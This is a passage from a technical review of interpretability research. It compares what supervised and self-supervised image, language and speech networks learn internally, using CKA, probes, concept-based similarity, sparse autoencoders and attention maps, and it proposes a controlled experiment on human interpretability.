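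A network trained with labels can thus be nearly like one trained without them, while two networks trained with labels can be very different. The similarity seems to depend on whether the loss pulls a whole class together. *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?* (Zhang, Lu and Xuan, 2023) describes a related pattern, in which contrastive learning produces locally dense clusters and supervised training produces globally dense ones. In a contrastive network, a beagle photo can have other beagles as close neighbours even if beagles as a whole do not form one compact group.

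The weights of the contrastive and negatives-only networks grew steadily more different, while their representations stayed similar. A computation traced through one network's weights may therefore use different units in the other.

### Differences between pretext tasks

The choice of pretext task can change a network as much as training with labels does. *Understanding contrastive versus reconstructive self-supervised learning of Vision Transformers* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2022) used CKA to compare MoCo-v3, DINO and MAE, all ViT-B/16 networks trained on ImageNet. MoCo-v3 and DINO were very similar except in the last three blocks, even though one is contrastive and the other uses self-distillation. MAE differed from both starting in the early layers, most of all in its attention and normalization layers.

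Shekhar and colleagues then trained MAE further on ImageNet labels. Its layers became highly similar to those of a MoCo-v3 network trained without labels. By this measure, contrastive learning and training on labels produce similar representations, while masked reconstruction produces different ones.

A longer version of the work, *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023), also compared transformers with convolutional networks. Two networks with different architectures and similar objectives were generally more alike than two transformers with different objectives. The study also tested how easily a probe could read the ImageNet class:

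| Network | Linear probe, last layer | Linear probe, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| MAE | 67.7% | 70.1% |

Class information is harder to extract from MAE because some of it lies in earlier layers. Some is also in a form that a linear probe cannot use, since a three-layer probe on MAE's last layer scored 1.33 points higher than a linear one.

Shekhar and colleagues examined what the networks discard by training an image generator to recreate photos from each network's final vector. Any detail that varied between recreations of the same photo was missing from the vector. With DINO and MoCo-v3, objects could appear flipped from left to right, but with MAE they kept their orientation. A probe for left-right orientation might therefore do better on MAE than on the other two, even though MAE is harder to read for object class.

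*Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found that reconstruction separated concepts in street scenes better than two other pretext tasks did. The researchers trained the same encoder on the same photos of German cities with each task. For each photo and concept, they fitted a vector that picks out the concept's pixels from the network's activations. They then measured how well the vectors for roads, buildings, vegetation, cars and people formed separate clusters, using the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters. The encoder trained to reconstruct images by removing noise scored 0.73, compared with 0.54 for matching two views, 0.53 for predicting the position of a patch and 0.43 for an untrained network.

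The best and worst pretext tasks were therefore 0.20 apart, twice the gap between the worst task and no training. The study had no supervised network, and removing noise differs from filling in hidden patches. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that MAE's low scores on ImageNet are typical of all reconstruction.

### Comparing networks concept by concept

CKA gives a single number per pair of layers. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method that also shows what differs. It works one object class at a time:

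1. Cut photos of the class into patches and record each network's activations A.
2. Break the activations down into ten concepts, A ≈ UW, where U gives the strength of each concept in each patch.
3. Use a sparse linear regression to predict the second network's concept strengths, U₂, from the first network's activations, A₁.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real strengths for each concept.

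A correlation near 1 means that one network contains the information behind the other's concept, even if no single unit represents it. As a check, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained one network to associate a pink square with a species of duck and another to ignore the square. The activations of the network trained to ignore the square could not predict the other's pink-square concept, and the similarity was about 0.

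They then compared DINO and MAE, both pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to identify birds. Both networks were 71.2% accurate. Their average concept similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.89 for two DINO networks fine-tuned with different random seeds. One of DINO's concepts was the tail of a blue jay. Predictions of this concept from MAE were too low for patches that showed the tail and too high for seemingly random ones, so MAE does not appear to represent the tail separately.

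The gap between 0.80 and 0.89 is hard to interpret. Both DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights, which probably made them more alike than two separately pretrained networks would be and so widened the gap. But fine-tuning on the same bird labels may have narrowed it by bringing DINO and MAE closer together, as it did with MAE and MoCo-v3 in Shekhar and colleagues' experiment.

The two methods also give conflicting results about which layers correspond. Shekhar and colleagues used CKA on pretrained networks and found that the first quarter of MAE resembled the first half of DINO. Kondapaneni and colleagues used a simpler version of the concept method on fine-tuned networks and found the reverse, with the first three layers of DINO resembling the first eight of MAE. Either the fine-tuning or the measure could explain the difference. Comparing two networks at the same depth may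 therefore pair layers that don't correspond.

### Similar errors

If the objectives produced very different networks, one might expect them to make different mistakes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones. They measured whether two networks fail on the same images with

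κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right on 80% of images. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

On silhouettes, line drawings and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, supervised and contrastive networks were as consistent with each other, measured by κ, as networks within each group were. Both kinds were much less consistent with people. As Geirhos and colleagues added more noise to photos, a supervised ResNet-50 increasingly classified them as "knife" and three contrastive networks increasingly classified them as "clock", while people spread their errors across many classes.

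Most networks of both kinds also relied on texture more than shape. The SimCLR networks chose texture in 58% to 61% of cases, less often than the other contrastive networks but about as often as a supervised Inception-V3. In the histology study, however, self-supervised networks depended more on texture than supervised ones. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which the image distortions used in training affected the preference for texture more than the objective or the architecture did. Different distortions could therefore explain the disagreement.

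Similar errors are weak evidence of similar internal representations. The contrastive networks could not label images until researchers added linear classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so the final step of every network was trained on the same labels. In the example with dogs and cars, networks P and R would make the same mistakes if both used only their object unit to tell the two apart, but the CKA between them is 0.71 because R also represents colour. Error patterns cannot show how much else a network represents or how hard it would be to interpret.

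### Which tools separate the networks, and at which layers

CKA finds little difference between supervised and contrastive networks in the early and middle layers, but a clear difference near the end. How tightly each class clusters in the last layer also differs. Probes for object class don't distinguish the networks well, because class becomes easier to decode from layer to layer in both. Their error patterns hardly differ. Network Dissection finds different units in the two networks, but a researcher may have to look at the images to see that one unit detects half a dog and another the whole dog.

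Attention maps distinguish more kinds of network, starting in the middle layers. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) averaged the maps of six ViT-B/16 networks over 5,000 photos. In the middle and late layers, the supervised network and CLIP had sparse patterns that repeated across heads and layers and seemed to have no spatial meaning. The maps of DINO and MoCo-v3 focused on the main object, while those of MAE and BEiT, both trained by masking, covered more of the image. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the supervised network and CLIP have finished analysing the scene by then and use their late layers to reach a decision.

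All six networks had attention heads that attend to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, such as the one just to the left. Walmer and colleagues think transformers need these heads to detect how features are arranged, which convolutional networks can do without them. An analysis of these heads should therefore apply to both supervised and self-supervised networks.

Networks trained with masked reconstruction are easier to tell apart from the others. CKA distinguishes MAE from DINO and MoCo-v3 within the first few blocks, and a linear probe for object class distinguishes them after the last block. A single dictionary of features learned from both networks could show which features account for such differences, but none of these studies applied one to a matched pair.

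Colin and colleagues took all their features from the last layer, where supervised and contrastive networks differ most. If the middle layers of their networks are as similar as those in Grigg and colleagues' comparison, people might find them about equally easy to understand, but nobody has tested this.

### What the studies held fixed

The table covers the main comparisons in this reference. "Mostly" means the networks match with small exceptions, and a dash means the match is unconfirmed.

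| Study | Method | Supervised network | Data | Size | Architecture | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Network Dissection | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly | – |
| Laina and colleagues | Reverse probing | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Dorszewski and colleagues | CLIP-Dissect | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | – |
| Li and colleagues | Probe for shared objects | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | – |
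| *The Signs Were Always There* | Single units | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Colin and colleagues | Tests on people | Yes | No | Mostly | Mostly | – |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Automatic SAE scores | Yes | No | No | Mostly | – |
| Caron and colleagues | Attention maps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Walmer and colleagues | Attention maps, CKA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Geirhos and colleagues | Error patterns | Yes | Yes | No | No | – |
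| You | Network Dissection, saliency | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Grigg and colleagues | CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Luthra and colleagues | CKA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Image similarity, probes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shekhar and colleagues | CKA, probes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Kondapaneni and colleagues | Concept similarity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
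| Paulke and colleagues | Concept clusters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

No study in the table combines matched training with tests on people. Luthra and colleagues' comparison is the only one that has both a supervised network and "Yes" in every column, but they measured similarity and accuracy, not how hard the networks are to interpret. Colin and colleagues measured how well people understand both kinds of network, but the networks had learned from different images.

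### The missing experiment

Such an experiment could start with Luthra and colleagues' training setup and Colin and colleagues' tasks. Researchers would train each network on class prediction, contrastive learning, self-distillation or masked reconstruction, keeping the architecture, starting weights, photos and number of epochs the same. They would train a sparse autoencoder with the same settings on each network, then ask people to click where its features fire and to describe those features.

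Adding Luthra and colleagues' other two losses would make the experiment more informative. Labels have a growing influence on how the network groups photos as the loss changes from contrastive to negatives-only to supervised contrastive. If labels make features easier to understand because they pull each class together, the negatives-only network should score about the same as the contrastive one, and the supervised contrastive network should score higher.

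The comparison would need several networks for each objective, trained from different starting weights. The two supervised networks in Colin and colleagues' study were 5.7 points apart on the clicking task, although they also differed in size. Without repeated training runs, nobody can tell whether a gap that large comes from the objective or from chance.

Comparisons should cover more than one training length. *Tradeoffs Between Contrastive and Supervised Learning* (2021) found that with small training budgets, supervised pretraining on ImageNet consistently beat comparable contrastive pretraining on eight image collections. After equally short training, a contrastive network may therefore be harder to understand because it has learned less. Testing features at several points in training would show whether a gap in interpretability closes. Image distortion can also confound the comparison,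 because strong colour distortion helps SimCLR but hurts a supervised network. Training with each objective under both weak and strong distortion would separate the effect of the objective from that of the distortion.

Colin and colleagues picked the features that contribute most to predicting ImageNet classes, which may favour supervised networks. Randomly sampling features that fire often enough to test would avoid this. Testing features from a middle layer would show whether any gap is limited to the end of the network, and testing features from an untrained network would show how much people can guess from the photos alone.

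Training the networks is feasible at a modest scale, since Liu and colleagues trained theirs on four graphics processors over three days. The tests on people would take more work. Four objectives, with three training runs each and two layers per network, would give 24 sets of features, four times as many as Colin and colleagues tested with about 440 participants.

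## Evidence from language and speech models

Researchers have studied the inner workings of large language models in more detail than those of any other neural networks, and these models are self-supervised because they learn by next-token prediction. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) lists ready-made sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma-2, LLaMA-3.1 and other language models, but only one earlier sparse autoencoder study for audio. Research on language models shows that people can interpret self-supervised networks, but not whether these networks are easier or harder to interpret than supervised ones, because a large language model rarely has a supervised counterpart of the same size. To train one, people would have to label about as much text as the language model is trained on.

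### Language modelling and translation

Translation comes closest to supervised training on a large amount of text, because people wrote the target sentences. But a translated sentence, like a caption, gives a network much more guidance than a class label.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared language modeling and translation on the same 5 million English sentences from news text. The networks were LSTMs, an older kind that reads a sentence one word at a time. The two-way language model consisted of two networks, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. Other networks learned to predict the following sentence or to reproduce their own input.

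Probes then predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels for the word's role in the sentence. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in per cent, on each network's best layer. In the last column, the probe trained on 1% of the labelled sentences.

| Training task | Part of speech | Supertag | Supertag, 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way language modelling | 96.6 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
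| Translation | 96.0 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 94.3 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Reproducing the input | 92.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| Forward language modelling | 94.7 | 84.0 | 74.3 |
| None (random weights) | 93.8 | 85.4 | 62.0 |

Grammar was slightly easier to read from the two-way language model than from the translation network, but the choice of self-supervised task mattered far more. A network trained to reproduce its input had lower supertag scores than an untrained network when the probe had all its training data. Removing attention, which lets the part of the translation network that produces the German draw on individual English words, lowered that network's supertag accuracy by a full point. This was a larger effect than the gap between translation and language modelling.

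The forward language model, which predicts words in the same direction as GPT, did much worse than the translation model on supertags. In "she was running the office", the supertag for "running" shows that the verb takes an object, but a forward model hasn't processed the object by that point. So the result depends on which words are available to a network as well as on where its training targets come from.

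The untrained network's results are a reason for caution about probes in general. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the best network on part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman found that neighbouring words could be identified better from its activations than from those of any trained network, which would let a probe memorise combinations of words and their tags. With 1% of the data, the probe could no longer do this, and the untrained network fell 21 points behind on supertags.

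Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, ran a similar comparison on three transformers that shared the same data, architecture and starting weights. They trained one to translate, one to predict the next word and one to fill in hidden words. To compare layers, they used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of units in one layer that correlate most strongly with combinations in another.

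The translation network resembled the hidden-word network more than either resembled the next-word network. Voita and colleagues suggest this is because translating and filling in hidden words both use the whole sentence, and both concern the current word rather than the next one. As in the comparisons of image networks, a self-supervised network can be more like a supervised network than like another self-supervised one.

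### Arbitrary pretraining tasks

If a network's interpretability depended on how meaningful its training task is to people, grammar should be hard to find in a network trained on an arbitrary task. Alajrami and Aletras (2022) tested this in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*. They trained versions of BERT, a transformer that normally learns by filling in hidden words, on five self-supervised tasks using the same 2.7 billion tokens.

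The two linguistic tasks were predicting a hidden word and spotting words that had been shuffled or replaced at random. In the third task, the model predicted only the hidden word's first character. In the fourth, it predicted the remainder when the sum of the numeric codes of the word's characters is divided by 5. For "cat", the codes 99, 97 and 116 add up to 312, so the answer is 2. In the fifth, the answer was a random number from 0 to 4.

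Nine probes tested for properties such as sentence length, verb tense and whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. The first column of results is a plain average of the nine published accuracies:

| Pretraining task | Average of nine probes | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden word | 76.4 | 86.5 |
| Shuffled or random words | 78.1 | 91.3 |
| First character | 76.4 | 85.0 |
| Remainder of character codes | 76.1 | 82.7 |
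| Random answer | 67.3 | 68.9 |

The character-code task is almost impossible for a person, but the network trained on it did nearly as well as the one trained to predict whole words. The network trained to spot shuffled words has an advantage on the swapped-word probe because the probe closely resembles its training task. Even training on random answers gave better results than no training, for which Alajrami and Aletras cite earlier figures that average 58.2. With a smaller, eight-layer BERT, the network trained on random answers scored within 2 points of the one trained to predict hidden words.

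Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the networks mainly learn which words occur together, and that the data and model size may matter more than the pretraining objective. But they trained each probe on 100,000 sentences, and Zhang and Bowman's results show that large probe datasets can hide differences between networks. They also didn't test a network trained on human labels.

The translation comparisons and the BERT experiment are dated because they used far smaller networks than current language models. Later controlled studies have mostly addressed a different question. For example, *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares next-token prediction with hidden-word prediction and finds that the latter generally leads to better results on text representation tasks. Both tasks are self-supervised, and the comparison concerns performance, not interpretability.

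### A readable output vocabulary

One practical advantage of language models comes from their output. A next-token predictor has a learned vector u_w for every token w in its vocabulary. It turns its final activations h into probabilities with

p(w) = exp(u_w·h) / Σᵥ exp(u_v·h)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers can put the activations of a middle layer into the same formula and get a list of words there too.

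Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with the vectors (2, 1) for "tail", (1, 1) for "head" and (0, 1) for "car". After "the dog wagged its", the final activations are (2, 1), so the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and "tail" has a probability of 87%. If a middle layer has the activations (0.5, 1), the scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, and "tail" is already the most likely word at 51%. Comparing the layers shows how the prediction develops through the network.

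This is possible because all layers of a transformer add to the same running total, but training ties only the final activations to the vocabulary. A middle layer can store information in directions that match no word vector, so the list of words may be misleading.

Most self-supervised image networks have no vocabulary of output words, so saliency maps for them need a probe or a similarity score. MAE outputs pixels, which people can view but not read as words.

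The interpretability advantage comes from having outputs that people can read, rather than from training with labels. A supervised image classifier has a readable vocabulary of class names. A translation network is also trained on labeled data, but its encoder has no such vocabulary because, as Voita and colleagues point out, no single encoder state predicts an output word.

Text may also be easier to explain than other data, whatever the training objective. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a language model that reads text and generates speech as tokens. An automatic method labelled the features in one layer, and the researchers tested how well each label separated new examples that activate the feature from examples that don't. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, text features scored 0.921, audio features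 0.653 and features that respond to both 0.558. All the features come from one network, so the gap can't be due to a difference between supervised and self-supervised training. Either the audio features are less clear or the labelling method handles sound badly.

### Speech models with and without transcripts

Speech offers a more direct comparison, because some widely used models learn from audio alone and others from transcripts. The self-supervised models wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT hide short stretches of a recording and learn to identify a code that stands for the missing sound. Their losses have the same form as SimCLR's, but compare the network's output for the hidden stretch with vectors for the codes. HuBERT's loss covers all codes, while wav2vec 2.0's covers the correct code and a sample of codes from elsewhere in the recording. Whisper is supervised and learns to transcribe speech.

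*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compared small versions of the two models, both with 12 transformer layers of 768 units. It studied a feature of African American English in which speakers drop the last consonant of words such as "test". The 6,760 examples came from recordings of people in Washington, DC and Detroit.

In both models, probes correctly identified whether a speaker had dropped the final "t" or "d" about 70% to 80% of the time. In a second test, a probe trained on the "n" in words missing their final "t" or "d" distinguished full "nt" endings from full "nd" endings, with best-layer accuracies of 93.5% in wav2vec 2.0 and 95% in Whisper. Mojarad and Tang conclude that both models retain cues to the missing consonant. They report using different speakers for training and testing but do not mention using different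 words, so the probes may partly have recognised whole words.

The models differed more in which layers held the information. On the second test, accuracy peaked around layer 9 in both, then dropped sharply in wav2vec 2.0 but only moderately in Whisper. Mojarad and Tang attribute differences between the models to pretraining strategy, but the training data also differed. Wav2vec 2.0 learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks, and Whisper from about 680,000 hours of audio in many languages. Whisper also takes a spectrogram as input rather than the raw sound wave, and has a separate decoder that generates the text.

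A controlled experiment without any supervised model gives another reason to doubt that missing transcripts cause the late drop. HuBERT is trained in rounds. In the first round, the network learns codes made by clustering simple acoustic measurements. A new network then learns codes made by clustering the first network's activations. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, gave HuBERT the contrastive loss of wav2vec 2.0 and left everything else unchanged. They trained both versions for two rounds and used CCA to measure how strongly each layer's activations correlated with phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), words and speakers.

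Changing the loss had little effect. After one round of training, the correlation with words peaked at about 0.6 in the middle layers and fell almost to its starting level by the last layer. After two rounds, it peaked at about 0.66 and fell much less, while the last layers lost information about the speaker. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as long as both rounds together still resembled the first-round networks. The late drop in wav2vec 2.0 may therefore come from the way it makes its codes, and a self-supervised model can avoid much of this drop.

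*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) found a similar change in HuBERT. The average score of linear phoneme probes on the last three layers rose from 0.56 at the end of the first round to 0.72 at the end of the second. According to the study, absolute scores should not be compared between HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, because their objectives and training settings differ. Comparisons with Whisper require even more caution.

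### Features and units in audio models

Aparin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on HuBERT and Whisper, again in versions with 12 layers of 768 units. Each dictionary had 6,144 features. They counted two features as a match if the moments at which both fired made up more than half of the moments at which either did:

| Layer | HuBERT features matched in a second HuBERT dictionary | HuBERT features matched in Whisper |
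|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 50 |
| 4 | 1,768 | 95 |
| 7 | 2,930 | 65 |
| 10 | 4,295 | 125 |
| 12 | 3,164 | 180 |

The second HuBERT dictionary differed from the first only in its random starting weights. HuBERT and Whisper therefore have very different features, even allowing for the method's instability. Aparin and colleagues think both the data and the objective explain the difference. They say HuBERT was trained on 60,000 hours of audio, but the name of the version they used suggests it was trained on the 960-hour audiobook collection.

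Different features are not necessarily harder to understand. Aparin and colleagues labelled a feature with a phoneme if the phoneme was present most of the time the feature fired. In the last layer, these labels identified the phoneme 92% of the time for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. The test is lenient, because about 50 features are active at a typical moment and only one needs the correct label. Automatic descriptions were less useful for speech in both models. The captioning system was trained mostly on music and other sounds, and it described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

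The audio study closest to a direct test, *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024), reached a less favourable conclusion about self-supervised networks. It compared AST, a supervised transformer, with BEATs, which learned by masked prediction. Both were trained on AudioSet, a large collection of sounds. A captioning model described the five clips that activated each unit most, and the researchers sorted the sentences in these descriptions into 11 groups. A unit counted as interpretable if at least four of its five clips had a sentence in the same group.

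The share of uninterpretable units fell from early to late layers in AST but stayed about the same throughout BEATs. Wu and colleagues conclude that self-supervised learning encourages polysemantic units, while supervised training gradually narrows what units respond to.

But the test favoured AST. Its clips came from ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of sound, and all of AST's layers had been trained on ESC-50's labels. For BEATs, only a final classifier had been trained on them. When Wu and colleagues trained all of BEATs on ESC-50, units in its deeper layers also became more focused. This is good evidence that training on labels can make a network's units more focused for the sounds those labels cover. It is weaker evidence about the original pretraining, because Wu and colleagues report no comparison of AST and BEATs before either was trained on ESC-50.

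Self-supervised pretraining doesn't prevent units from specialising. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, found that some units in a self-supervised audio model responded to particular classes, and that together these units covered many of the classes in tasks new to the model. Some units responded to several classes that share a property, such as musical pitch. A test that groups clips only by what made the sound could count such a unit as polysemantic, even though people can easily say what it detects.
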